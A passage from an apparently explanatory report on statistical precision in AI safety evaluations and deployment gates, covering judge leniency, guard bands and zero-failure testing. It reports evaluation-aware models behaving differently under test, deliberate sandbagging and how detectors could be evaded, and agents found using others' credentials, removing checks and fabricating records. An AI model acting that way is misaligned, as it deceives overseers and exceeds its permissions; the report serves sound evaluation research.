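A perfect scorer makes no wrong decisions, so a measure of the judge's accuracy should give it 100%. Φ(λ) does not, because it is a ratio of squared distances. Livingston-Lewis accuracy does not either, because it treats the ten facts as a sample and estimates how often a result would be right for the wider pool they came from, which is useful for assessing the checklist rather than the judge.

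Both measures make this judge look worse than it is, but a measure can also make a judge look better. In a simulation, the checklist was not a sample, and the judge's long-run verdicts differed from the gold labels. Accuracy against the judge's own true score was 3 to 8 percentage points too high, so an evaluator relying on that figure would have been overconfident in the gate.

### Checking a judge against gold labels

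Zhu recommends calculating every coefficient twice, once on the judge's verdicts and once on the gold labels, so that readers can see what a perfect scorer would get. Evaluators should also report how often the judge wrongly accepts and how often it wrongly rejects, both overall and for each checklist line. Five of the 130 lines accounted for 25 of this judge's 85 errors, so rewriting a few lines might prevent many of them.

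Once these rates are known, one can also correct an average. If the judge wrongly accepts a share a of the absent facts and wrongly rejects a share b of the present ones, then

true share = (observed share − a) / (1 − a − b)

Zhu's judge found 59.7% of the facts present, and the formula corrects this to (.597 − .104)/.895, or 55.1%, which is the true figure. The two must match here because the error rates come from the same answers. The 95% interval for the rate of wrong acceptances is 5.5% to 15.5%, so the corrected figure could be anywhere from about 52% to 57%. A developer could correct a safety score in the same way, since it is also an average over many answers, but only if the judge's error rates on the new model's answers match those on the labelled ones.

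When gold labels are unavailable, Zhu suggests rewording the judge's instructions and measuring how much its verdicts change. This would detect sensitivity to wording, but it would miss a judge that is equally lenient under every wording.

The exact numbers apply to one judge and one set of answers about science rather than safety. Zhu reused the same sentences in many answers, which probably made the task easier than real marking. If the 30 answers without usable verdicts count as wrong decisions, the share of right decisions at a pass mark of five drops from 93% to 80%, so a gate needs a rule for answers the judge fails to score. Zhu ran the judge only once on this set, but in an earlier pilot with 20 answers, two runs gave identical scores.

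Other judges are lenient too. In *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?*, Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues (2025) compared four language models with human experts as raters of mental-health advice and found that the models systematically gave higher ratings. The models agreed well with the experts on how informative an answer was, but less reliably on empathy and safety.

Combining several judges helps only if their errors differ. In *aipsy-judge* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026), three judges from different developers scored 3,000 messages from chatbots. Of the messages that dealt with a crisis, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash marked 9.7% as failures and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked 30.8%. On a scale from 0 to 5, Gemini also rated crisis handling 1.89 points higher than a psychologist did. Even if the other two judges had matched the psychologist, the average of all three would have been 0.63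 points too high.

Keeman and Keeman also report that Gemini favoured messages from Google's own model, but favouritism can explain only part of the gap in scores. Gemini scored those messages 0.99 points higher than the other two judges did, and it scored all developers' messages about 0.70 points higher. Their only human reference was one psychologist from their own lab, which was releasing a competing judge.

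### When experts disagree about what is being measured

Gold labels exist only if somebody can say what the correct verdict is. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) reports the study of three psychiatrists that Caban cites. Four language models each answered 90 invented messages, written as if from people with mental-health problems. The psychiatrists practised rating together for 90 minutes, then separately rated all 360 answers on eight qualities, using a five-point scale for each.

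Across all ratings, the reliability of a single psychiatrist was .269. It was lowest for qualities related to safety, namely boundaries and disclaimers (.087), the likelihood of harm (.161) and the severity of harm (.186). The highest value was only .295, for active listening. The psychiatrists also disagreed more about answers on suicide, self-harm and psychosis than about those on attention disorders.

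A lack of variety among the answers could partly explain coefficients this low, but it can't explain the pattern on boundaries. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the answers a 2, including 163 of the 170 that a colleague gave a 4.

In interviews afterwards, the psychiatrists explained why their scores differed. The stricter one gave a high mark only if the answer explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. The more lenient one was satisfied if the answer suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. A third cared most about whether the user would seek help, and thought a safe but cold answer could fail to encourage that.

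Averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings raises the reliability from .269 to .525 by the Spearman-Brown formula, and averaging 25 would raise it to .90. The formula treats the disagreement as random error, but psychiatrists may also disagree because they apply different standards. Suppose half the psychiatrists on a large panel hold the strict view and give an answer a 2, and the other half hold the lenient view and give it a 4. The average is 3.0. The average is 3.5 on a panel where three-quarters hold the lenient view. With a pass mark of 3.25, the answer fails on the first panel and passes on the second, and adding psychiatrists in the same proportions makes each result more repeatable without changing it.

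Jafari and colleagues doubt that more training or discussion would resolve the disagreement, because one psychiatrist would have to give up a defensible view. They may be too pessimistic about boundaries, since a developer could decide whether an answer must include an explicit reminder, and raters could then apply that rule consistently. Someone would still have to justify the rule on grounds other than the raters' agreement.

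Some of the evidence for coherent principles is also weaker than Jafari and colleagues suggest. The strict psychiatrist gave the highest scores on the two harm scales, which they interpret as seeing the most potential harm. But they describe 5 as the best score on these scales, so the highest scores would mean the least harm. Each psychiatrist rated each answer only once, so the study can't separate differences of principle from ordinary inconsistency.

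### Eight safety benchmarks and no single safety ability

Automated safety benchmarks have a similar problem, because they can measure different things under one name. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected the answers of up to 192 language models to eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 questions in total. They estimated each model's ability on each benchmark, then used factor analysis to look for a small number of underlying qualities that could explain the correlations between benchmarks.

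A single factor explained only 47% of the variation between models, while three factors explained 77%. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. They are confident that there are at least two factors but less sure about the third. They also warn that the names only summarise which benchmarks have correlated scores.

Two of the benchmarks that test whether models refuse harmful requests correlated with each other at .89. Both correlated at around −.7 with a benchmark that tests whether models answer harmless requests that look harmful. A model can therefore raise its score on the first two by refusing more of everything. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to how strictly models refused.

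If a developer averaged all eight benchmarks into one "safety score", the score would depend on how many benchmarks of each kind the developer had included, even if its SEM was small. A high score on truthfulness shouldn't make up for a low one on refusals if the gate is meant to stop models that help with dangerous requests.

### Models that behave differently in tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. The model may recognize a test by its invented data, inconsistent replies from simulated tools, or obstacles that look planted. If it then behaves differently than it would in real use, every repetition of the test contains the same distortion.

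Six AI models all did worse at respecting warnings in a test than in similar situations in anonymised records from OpenAI's programming tool Codex, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen published the study on 3 November, and Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes it. People usually worry about the opposite, that models will behave better when they detect a test.

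The models' written reasoning mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test runs, depending on the model, and in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real cases. Their interpretation of the test's purpose seems to have mattered more. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they inferred that they were supposed to resist malicious instructions. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match test cases to real ones only approximately and that six models are a small sample. Still, a developer can't assume that the distortion raises the model's score and correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount.

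The effect also varies between models. In November 2026, peralice gave two Anthropic models a programming task on which they could cheat, and reported the results in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*. Adding one sentence that called the task part of a benchmark reduced Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a couple of days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. If it holds up, a correction worked out for one version could be badly wrong for the next.

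A larger experiment by Ray, Srivastava and colleagues supports this. They gave ten models everyday dilemmas and a rule to follow, and told them either that their answers might be monitored or that they would not be. Fadelli reports in *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* that the average gap in rule-following between the two conditions ranged from about 5 to 50 percentage points across models. About a quarter of the variation in these gaps came from particular combinations of a model and the value it had to set aside, such as sympathy. The rules were worded differently for each value, which may explain some of that variation.

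Other findings suggest that awareness of being tested has a smaller effect on behavior. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.8 showed signs of evaluation awareness and of reasoning about how its answers would be graded, but that these had only modest effects on its behavior.

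However, counting how often a model mentions the test may miss much of the problem. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internal activity of six models. In all six, a simple classifier could use this activity to tell test prompts from deployment prompts better than chance, whether or not the model mentioned a test. This result alone doesn't prove that the difference affects what the models do.

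Anthropic tested the effect on behavior more directly in Claude Opus 4.6 by suppressing internal activity associated with evaluation awareness. According to the passage Ivanov quotes in *igor ivanov s shortform*, misaligned behavior then increased moderately, to a higher rate than two earlier Claude models showed without the suppression. This suggests the ordinary test results were somewhat too favorable. Suppressing other, similar activity had much less effect, so the size of the correction depends on which activity is suppressed.

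Some evaluators have declined to use results for this reason. Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of extreme scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model had often recognised them as tests, according to a passage quoted by Willison (2025). Apollo, an outside evaluator, decided that it could learn little about the alignment of Opus 4.6 without substantial further experiments.

### Deliberate underperformance and weak elicitation

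On a test of dangerous capabilities, a low score counts as safe, so a model that deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging, would look safer than it is. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) cites earlier work in which leading models, when told to, did badly on dangerous tasks while keeping their general performance. This shows that the models can sandbag, but not how often they would do so unprompted.

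A score can also be too low because of weak elicitation, meaning the evaluator didn't bring out what the model can do. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task 20% of the time when given one attempt. Repeating the test a thousand times would give a precise estimate of that 20%, but someone misusing the model could make ten attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Better tools or more training might raise that chance further.

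To find out how well elicitation works, researchers need models whose real ability they know. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes the common approach of training a model to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. Researchers then try to recover the ability without the password. Success shows that a method can recover an ability hidden this way, but it is weaker evidence that the method would work on a model that has learned to hide something for other reasons.

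Neuropsychologists have a similar problem with patients who exaggerate their symptoms, so they use tests where guessing gives a known result. On 100 questions with four options each, someone who knows nothing should get about 25 right, and will rarely get fewer than 15. A score of 8 suggests that the person recognised the right answers and avoided them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applied this idea to small language models told to underperform. The models tended to favour certain answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers, so a score at or above the guessing level does not prove honest effort.

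### Tests for improbable answer patterns

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried a more general method from educational testing, based on item response theory. A pupil who gets the hard questions right and the easy ones wrong has an improbable pattern of answers, even if the total score looks normal, and may have cheated or answered carelessly. A person-fit statistic measures how improbable the pattern is.

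Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. They call this sandbagging, though the models were hiding their normal behavior rather than their capability. The instruction applied to every question, only to the type of harm where the model was weakest, or only when a trigger phrase appeared. The researchers set the test so that it would wrongly flag 10% of ordinary models.

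| Where the instruction applied | Runs flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest type of harm | 28 of 31 | 90% |
| After a trigger phrase | 29 of 30 | 97% |
| Every question | 11 of 31 | 35% |

The test caught between 80% and 100% of the selective cases, depending on the wording of the instruction. Each of these figures comes from only 10 or 11 runs, so a result of 8 out of 10 is compatible with a long-run rate of about 44% to 97%.

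The test does poorly when the instruction applies to every question, because a model that acts more cautious throughout looks just like one that really is more cautious. Comparing each model with its own earlier results caught 84% of these cases, and the two methods together caught at least 94% of runs of each kind. But a new model has no earlier results, and a developer that uses an earlier version's results has to assume that version behaved normally when tested.

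A flag is also weak evidence by itself. If 50 out of 1,000 models underperform selectively and the test catches 90% of them, it flags 45 of them, along with 95 of the 950 honest models, so about two-thirds of its flags are false. A clean result can be even weaker evidence. If the 50 models underperform on every question and the test catches 35% of them, 3.7% of the models it clears underperform, compared with 5% of all the models tested.

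The experiment used only models that followed an instruction. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that these may be easier to catch than models that vary their answers strategically, and they did not test models trained to evade detection. *Option-Order Randomisation* notes that a sufficiently sophisticated model could evade its method by imitating a normal pattern of answers. Methods that look at internal activity often work on one model or one type of deception but not on another.

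### Evidence that could expose a repeated error

Gold labels can reveal scoring errors if the labelled sample contains enough unsafe answers. If a judge catches all 60 unsafe answers in a sample, its long-run miss rate could still be nearly 5%. When only 1% of a model's answers are unsafe, an evaluator would have to label about 6,000 random answers to find 60. Collecting unsafe answers deliberately is quicker, and it is a valid way to estimate the miss rate if those answers resemble the unsafe ones the new model would give. Where experts disagree about principles, as the psychiatrists did, someone must choose a definition before labelling can begin.

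Gold labels don't show whether a model behaves differently in tests than in real use, because they only improve the scoring of the tests. To find out, a developer has to compare test results with real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did. Before release, the only real users may be employees or a small group of customers, whose requests can differ from the public's. Rare harms are also hard to find this way. If a harm occurs once in 100,000 conversations, a developer has to check about 300,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the same lenient judge scores both the tests and the real conversations, the comparison may not reveal its leniency, because both scores are affected.

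Replaying real conversations in a test is a partial substitute. According to Infobae, OpenAI warns that models may also detect this kind of test if the simulated tools respond inconsistently.

The remaining option is to use methods that are unlikely to fail in the same way. If two judges each miss 10% of unsafe answers and their errors are independent, only 1% get past both, but if they have the same blind spot, the full 10% do, even though the judges' perfect agreement looks reassuring. Judges from different developers may still share a blind spot because they were trained similarly. Examining the model's internal activity or searching hard for failures is more likely to have different weaknesses from a benchmark.

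OpenAI runs such searches using AI agents with a large computing budget to look for failures in other models. The agents found models that had used other people's credentials to finish a task, removed checks that were in their way, and fabricated records without telling the user. A search like this can prove that a problem exists, but it deliberately looks for the worst cases, so it doesn't provide a failure rate to compare with a cut score.

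## How the cost of a wrong decision sets the precision required

An SEM of 3 points may be good enough for one deployment gate and far too large for another, depending on how harmful a wrong decision would be. A wrong decision either releases an unsafe model or holds back a safe one. A developer that knows roughly how bad each mistake would be can work out how much measurement error it can accept.

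Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser applied this way of thinking to psychological tests in *Psychological Tests and Personnel Decisions* (1957). They valued a test by how much it improves an employer's decisions over the best the employer could do without it, minus the cost of testing. On this view, a fairly unreliable test can be worth using if the employer knows little else about the applicants. Even a very reliable test is worthless if the employer has to hire everyone who applies.

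Mellenbergh and van der Linden, in *The internal and external optimality of decisions based on tests*, likewise argued that psychometricians should judge a pass or fail procedure by how good its decisions are, not how consistent. For example, a gate that approves every model is perfectly consistent, but it also approves any model that should fail.

### When to approve

Let p be the chance that a model is unsafe, given all the evidence. Let A be the cost of a false approval and B the cost of a false block, and suppose correct decisions cost nothing. Approving then has an expected cost of p × A, and blocking has an expected cost of (1 − p) × B. Approving is cheaper when

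p < B / (A + B)

If a false approval is 20 times as bad as a false block, the developer should approve only if p is below 1/21, or 4.8%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) derives the same rule in terms of odds.

The model that scores 84 on the safety benchmark, where the limit is 80 and the SEM is 3 points, has about a 9% chance of a true score below 80. This assumes that errors are normally distributed and that the developer has no earlier evidence about the model. If a true score below 80 means a model is unsafe, the developer should block this one, even though it scored above the limit and is probably safe.

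To bring the chance down to 4.8%, the score has to be 1.67 SEMs above the limit, which is 85. This 5-point margin is a guard band.

### Guard bands

Guard bands come from metrology, the science of physical measurement. A guard band is a margin by which a measurement must clear the specification limit before the item is accepted. The International Organization of Legal Metrology's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), which reproduces the guide JCGM 106, explains how inspectors should use guard bands to decide whether an item meets its specification. Without one, an item that measures right at the limit has about a 50% chance of being on the wrong side of it. Adding a guard band reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections. One engineering standard sets a default guard band of two standard errors, which limits the chance that an accepted part is faulty to 2.3%.

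The guard band goes on the other side of the limit when wrongly failing someone is the worse mistake. In one of the guide's examples, police measure speeds with a standard error of 2% and want to be 99.9% sure that a driver broke a limit of 100 km/h. They should issue a ticket only when the measured speed is 107 km/h or more.

The table applies the approval rule to the safety benchmark. The last two columns give the chance of blocking a model whose true score is 84, which is 4 points on the safe side.

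| Cost of a false approval, in false blocks | Highest acceptable chance of being unsafe | Guard band | Score required, SEM 3 | Safe model blocked, SEM 3 | Safe model blocked, SEM 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | none | 80.0 | 9% | 0.4% |
| 5 | 17% | 0.97 SEM | 82.9 | 36% | 4% |
| 20 | 4.8% | 1.67 SEM | 85.0 | 63% | 16% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 2.33 SEM | 87.0 | 84% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 3.09 SEM | 89.3 | 96% | 66% |

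At a cost ratio of 20, a model whose true score is exactly 80 has a 4.8% chance of approval with either SEM, because the guard band shrinks along with the error. So a developer can cap the false approval rate for models at the limit even with a noisy test. But the noise makes the gate block most models that are only moderately safe, and better precision mainly reduces these false blocks.

OIML's guide has a similar example without a guard band. Cutting the measurement uncertainty to a fifth of its original value reduces false acceptances from 0.1% to 0.04% of all items, and reduces false rejections much more, from 1.5% to 0.07%.

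### Working out the SEM a gate needs

A developer can now replace the conventional .90 with a requirement of its own. It chooses a true score that the gate should usually approve, and how often it can tolerate blocking a model with that score. Suppose it wants to block a model 4 points on the safe side no more than 10% of the time. Such a model must then average at least 1.28 SEMs above the required score, which is itself 1.67 SEMs above the limit. Therefore

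SEM ≤ 4 / (1.67 + 1.28) = 1.36 points

The benchmark has to be about five times as long to reduce its SEM from 3 points to 1.36, by the square-root rule. If the developer only needs to recognise models 10 points on the safe side of the cutoff, an SEM of 3.4 is enough, and the existing benchmark already meets that.

No single reliability coefficient can express this requirement, because the same standard error of measurement (SEM) of 1.36 corresponds to a reliability of about .79 among the five leading models and above .99 among the 20 varied ones.

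### Earlier evidence about the model

The required score of 85 assumes that the developer knows nothing about the model before testing it. If the developer instead uses Kelley's formula to pull the score toward the average of the five leading models, the model needs about 90 to lower its chance of being unsafe to 4.8%. If the comparison group is the 20 varied models, it needs about 85.5. Reducing the SEM to 1 point lowers the required scores to about 82.1 and 81.7, respectively.

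Favourable evidence can justify a smaller guard band. In the guide's ball-bearing example, only 4.2% of the bearings are faulty before inspection, and the manufacturer wants no more than 0.1% of its output to be faulty bearings that pass. A guard band of 1.3 standard errors is enough. It also rejects 75 good bearings in every 1,000 produced, which is nearly two-thirds of all the rejected ones. (The guide describes them as 75 of every 1,000 that fail inspection, but its formula gives a share of all bearings.)

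The ball-bearing rule controls the average result over thousands of items. OIML distinguishes this from the risk for one particular item, given its measurement. A developer deciding about one model needs to know the risk for that model, given its score. A low average rate of false approvals doesn't justify approving a particular model that only just passed.

### Reversible and unequal mistakes

The *Standards* call for more precision when a decision is hard to undo, and the cost rule accounts for this through A and B. Suppose a developer offers a model only through its own servers and can withdraw it within days of discovering a problem. If this makes a false approval 5 times as bad as a false block instead of 20 times, the required score drops from 85.0 to 82.9. A developer that publishes the model's weights can't recall them, so it should use the higher figure. A false block also does less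 harm if the developer can test the model again in a month than if it has to abandon it.

The rule treats all false approvals as equally serious. *Reliability of test scores and decisions* (Traub and Rowley, 1980) sorts the research on pass or fail tests by loss function, which defines how serious a mistake is for a given true score. With a threshold loss, every mistake of one kind is equally serious. A linear loss grows in proportion to the distance between the true score and the limit, and a quadratic loss grows with the square of that distance.

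Suppose that at any given distance from the limit, a false approval does 20 times as much harm as a false block. The guard band is then 1.67 SEMs for threshold losses, 1.16 for linear losses and 0.93 for quadratic losses. The linear and quadratic bands are smaller because most mistakes happen near the limit, where those losses are small. Threshold losses suit a limit that marks a real change, such as the point where a model can complete a dangerous task without help. If the limit is a convenient point on a gradual scale, linear losses are probably more realistic.

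### Whether more testing is worth its price

More testing is worthwhile if it reduces the expected cost of mistakes by more than the testing costs. Suppose a developer's earlier evidence suggests a true score of about 84, with a standard deviation of 4, and a false approval again costs 20 times as much as a false block. Without further testing, the developer should block the model, because it has a 16% chance of being unsafe. The table gives the expected cost of mistakes as a multiple of the cost of one false block.

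| Test | Expected cost of mistakes |
|---|---|
| None (always block) | 0.84 |
| SEM of 3 points | 0.46 |
| SEM of 1.5 points | 0.23 |
| No measurement error | 0 |

If a false block costs $10 million, halving the SEM from 3 points to 1.5 is worth about $2.3 million, with about three-quarters of that coming from fewer false blocks. Halving the SEM takes four times as much testing, so it pays only if the additional testing costs less than $2.3 million.

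The calculation also depends on choosing the right kind of testing. In Anand's study, 30 questions from the MT-Bench benchmark scored by two judges were as reliable as 77 scored by one. The two-judge version is also cheaper if the judges charge the same, because it needs 60 verdicts instead of 77.

### Where the rule fails

The cost rule can't correct a systematic error, and OIML's guide assumes that inspectors have already corrected every significant one they know about. If a lenient judge raises a model's average score from 77 to 83, the model passes about 25% of the time when the required score is 85. That rises to about 91% if the developer reduces the SEM to 1 point and lowers the required score to 81.7. A developer that suspects a systematic error of up to 6 points could add 6 points to the guard band, but this would block many more safe models.

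The rule also depends on a reliable SEM. If the developer estimates the SEM from only five runs, the guard band should be about 2.2 SEMs instead of 1.67, because the estimate may be too low. Leaving out a source of error is a much bigger problem. If the score varies by 1 point when the developer repeats the same tasks but by 6 points with new tasks and tools, a guard band based on the 1-point figure lets a model exactly at the limit pass 39% of the time.

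People may also disagree about how bad each error is, because the two errors harm different people. Metrologists call the chance of a false acceptance the consumer's risk and the chance of a false rejection the producer's risk, after those usually harmed. A developer loses revenue when it blocks a safe model, but much of the harm from an unsafe one falls on others, so a developer that counts only its own losses will choose too small a guard band.

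Disagreement about the cost ratio may change the required score less than one would expect. Raising the ratio from 20 to 100 adds 2 points to the required score when the SEM is 3, and 1 point when the SEM is 1.5. At very high ratios, however, the guard band depends on how often errors of three or more SEMs occur, and few evaluations have enough data to show that a normal distribution predicts this frequency accurately.

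In *Standard Setting, Cut-Scores, and Incorrect Decisions*, the psychometrician Gregory Stone argues that choosing a pass mark is a judgment about what a person must have mastered, not a statistical problem. He also objects to deciding anyone's future on a single score. He is right that statistics can't supply the limit or the costs of a wrong decision, and OIML's guide also treats both as policy decisions. He also claims that there are no false results once someone has defined the standard, but a noisy score can still put a person on the wrong side of it.

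### Error bars for AI evaluations

Applying the rule to an AI model requires a standard error, and for years most published benchmark scores came without one. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set out a basic method. He treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a larger pool, so that the standard error of the average score is

√(variance of the question scores / number of questions)

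This formula fails when questions come in groups, such as several questions about one passage, because a single misreading of the passage may make all the answers wrong. On a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller's correction for groups made the standard error about three times as large, so the test was only as informative as roughly 1,000 independent questions.

Asking each question several times reduces the error variance up to a limit, and only adding new questions can reduce it further. In Miller's example, where the questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, six answers per question reduce the variance by 56%, and unlimited answers would reduce it by 67%.

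Miller, who wrote mainly for researchers comparing models, notes that one model's score usually has no inherent meaning. A single score does have meaning at a deployment gate, because the developer compares it with a fixed limit.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) showed that error bars of this kind are too narrow for small benchmarks. They rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), which justifies treating an average as normally distributed. In simulations with 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. As with the binomial formula, the problem is worst when a model gets everything right or everything wrong. If a model passes 20 out of 20 safety tests, its failure rate could still be as high as 14%. The paper recommends Bayesian intervals or intervals designed for proportions, such as the Wilson interval.

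Anand extended the work to benchmarks scored by language models. On four sets of questions scored from 0 to 5, two models had to differ by at least 0.41 to 1.24 points, depending on the set, before the difference could be distinguished from noise. The median improvement claimed in the published papers he checked was 0.28 points.

### What no failures can prove

Some gates require a low failure rate instead of a high score. If trials are independent and each has the same chance q of failing, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for q gives the 95% upper bound after a clean run:

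upper bound = 1 − .05^(1/n)

If a model gets through 299 trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is 1.0%. A model with a failure rate above 1% would get through that many trials without a failure less than 5% of the time. For n trials without a failure, the bound is about 3/n.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) notes that the expected number of failures is the failure rate times the number of requests, so a 1% rate could produce 10,000 failures in a million requests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes a way to learn more from a test that finds no failures. Researchers estimate the small chance that each test prompt has of producing a harmful answer, then use the pattern of these chances to forecast the highest chances among the prompts that real users will send.

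The upper bound is also different from the chance that the model is unsafe, which the cost rule needs. Suppose that before testing, the developer thinks the model is equally likely to be safe or to be unsafe with a failure rate of 1%. If a safe model never fails, 299 clean trials reduce the chance that the model is unsafe to about 4.7%, just below the cost rule's limit of 4.8%. If a safe model fails 0.5% of the time, they reduce it only to 18%, and by Kaur's formula the developer needs 595 clean trials. With the same failure rates but starting odds of 9 to 1 that the model is safe, 159 clean trials are enough.

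A zero-failure rule blocks many safe models because it rejects a model after a single unlucky failure. The developer can allow a few failures if it runs more trials. Under each rule in the table, a model with a failure rate of exactly 1% has a 5% chance of passing.

| Failures allowed | Trials needed | Chance of blocking a model that fails 0.1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 26% |
| 1 | 473 | 8% |
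| 2 | 628 | 3% |

As with the guard band, the extra testing leaves false approvals at the limit unchanged and reduces false blocks.

Kaur calculates that a model with a failure rate of 0.01% needs nearly 30,000 trials before its chance of passing them all falls below 5%. The largest of the eight test suites he examined has 2,100. For dangers that rare, he prefers other kinds of evidence to bigger benchmarks. He also points out that passing every trial is evidence about real use only if the test prompts resemble what users will ask.

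### When the trials come in groups

The 299 trials may consist of about 30 requests, each paraphrased ten times. If the model refuses one version of a request, it will probably refuse the others too. A standard correction divides the number of trials by the design effect,

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. With groups of ten and a correlation of .5, the design effect is 5.5. The 299 trials are then worth about 54 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 1% to about 5%.

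Kaur warns that putting this reduced number into the zero-failure formula gives only a rough answer. He prefers a beta-binomial model, in which each group has its own failure rate. For 30 groups of ten, this model gives an upper bound of about 3.4%. If the ten paraphrases in each group always gave the same result, there would be only 30 independent trials, and the bound would be 9.5%.

A run with no failures provides no information about the correlation, so the developer has to estimate it from other models or earlier versions, or assume the worst case.

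Repeated answers to one prompt are correlated in the same way. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on Claude 2, in which four of 328 prompts produced an answer that Anthropic judged harmful. Anthropic sampled five answers to each prompt, so the report gives the failure rate per prompt but not per answer, which is the rate users would experience.

*The Instability of Safety* (2025) compared single answers from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with the majority verdict over 20 answers to the same prompt. A single answer matched that verdict 92.5% of the time, and the majority of three answers matched it 95% of the time. But a majority verdict is a poor standard for deciding whether to deploy a model, because a model that gives a harmful answer 9 times out of 20 would count as safe on that prompt.

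### Second tests and repeated attempts

A developer whose model scores 83 when it needs 85 will want to test it again. Retesting can be reasonable, but its effect depends on how the developer uses the two scores. The table compares four rules for the benchmark with an SEM of 3 points, assuming each test uses new tasks and has independent errors.

| Rule | Chance of approving a model exactly at the limit | Chance of blocking a model with a true score of 84 |
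|---|---|---|
| One test; pass at 85.0 | 4.8% | 63% |
| Up to two tests; pass if either reaches 85.0 | 9.3% | 40% |
| Always two tests; pass if the average reaches 83.5 | 4.8% | 41% |
| Pass at 85.7; otherwise test again and pass if the average reaches 84.0 | 4.8% | 46% |

Counting only the better of the two scores nearly doubles the false approvals. Averaging the scores blocks almost as few safe models without increasing false approvals, because it also counts the worse one. If the developer keeps testing until the model passes, a model exactly at the limit has about a 39% chance of approval within ten attempts.

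The last rule often makes a second test unnecessary. A model with a true score of 90, for example, would pass the first test 92% of the time. The required scores must be slightly higher than in the other rules because the model gets two chances to pass. If the developer kept them at 85.0 and 83.5, the chance of approving a model at the limit would rise to about 7.6%.

A second test helps most when the first score is near the required one. After a first score of 83, the model needs about 84 on the second test to reach the required average of 83.5. After a first score of 70, it would need 97, so there is little point in testing again. The second test needs new tasks, because rerunning the same ones reduces only the variation between runs.

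Other fields plan for second tests in advance. The international standard *Statistical methods* includes a two-stage procedure for checking whether a product meets its specification, and the second stage is meant to reduce wrong decisions. OIML's guide describes a screening test for a banned growth hormone in farm animals, in which a laboratory follows up a suspicious result with a separate confirmation procedure.

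The same problem occurs with failure counts. *CORE-RL* (2026), which covers the testing of automated controllers, gives the number of trials needed to show with 90% confidence that a failure rate is below 5%: 45 with no failures, 77 with one and 105 with two. Each figure is correct if the tester chooses it beforehand. But if the tester starts with 45 trials, continues to 77 after one failure and then to 105 after a second, a system that fails exactly 5% of the time would pass about 18% of the time, more than the 10% that 90% confidence allows.

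*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that lets a developer check the results after every trial and stop at any time. The paper compares the method to a gambler betting against the claim that the failure rate is still too high. If the claim is true, the odds don't favour the gambler, so the chance that the stake ever grows 20-fold is at most 5%, however long the betting goes on. Once the stake has grown 20-fold, the developer can reject the claim and stop.

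In a simplified version for a limit of 1%, each clean trial could multiply the stake by 1.005 and each failure by 0.505. The stake would reach 20 after 601 clean trials in a row, compared with 299 trials for a test of fixed length. The extra trials are needed because the developer can stop at any time. After a failure, the developer needs about 137 more clean trials but doesn't have to start again.

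Li and colleagues' full method estimates a narrower quantity, the chance that the next trial reveals a kind of failure the developer hasn't seen before. This suits a developer that fixes each problem as it appears, but the guarantee doesn't cover known kinds of failure, so the developer still has to check that its fixes work.

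## How evaluation scores enter decisions to deploy an AI model

A developer can use a guard band only if it has set a limit and decided that the score will determine the outcome. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a framework for deciding when a model needs extra protection before release, but none of these frameworks includes a test score that determines the decision by itself. Scores affect their decisions less directly, and how precise a score must be depends on how the developer uses it.

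### Four ways to use a score

The simplest deployment rule is a fixed cutoff score with no other criteria. If the cutoff is 80, a model that scores 79 is not deployed. Calculations of guard bands and decision accuracy apply directly to this kind of rule.

A score can also trigger further review. The developer frequently runs a test that takes few resources, and calls in experts when the score passes an alert level. A false alarm uses some expert time, while a missed alert may end the inquiry, so the alert level should be well below the level that matters. Suppose a test of a dangerous capability has an SEM of 3 points, and a true score of 50 means the model is dangerous. If the alert level is 45, a model with a true score of exactly 50 will score too low to trigger review about 5% of the time.

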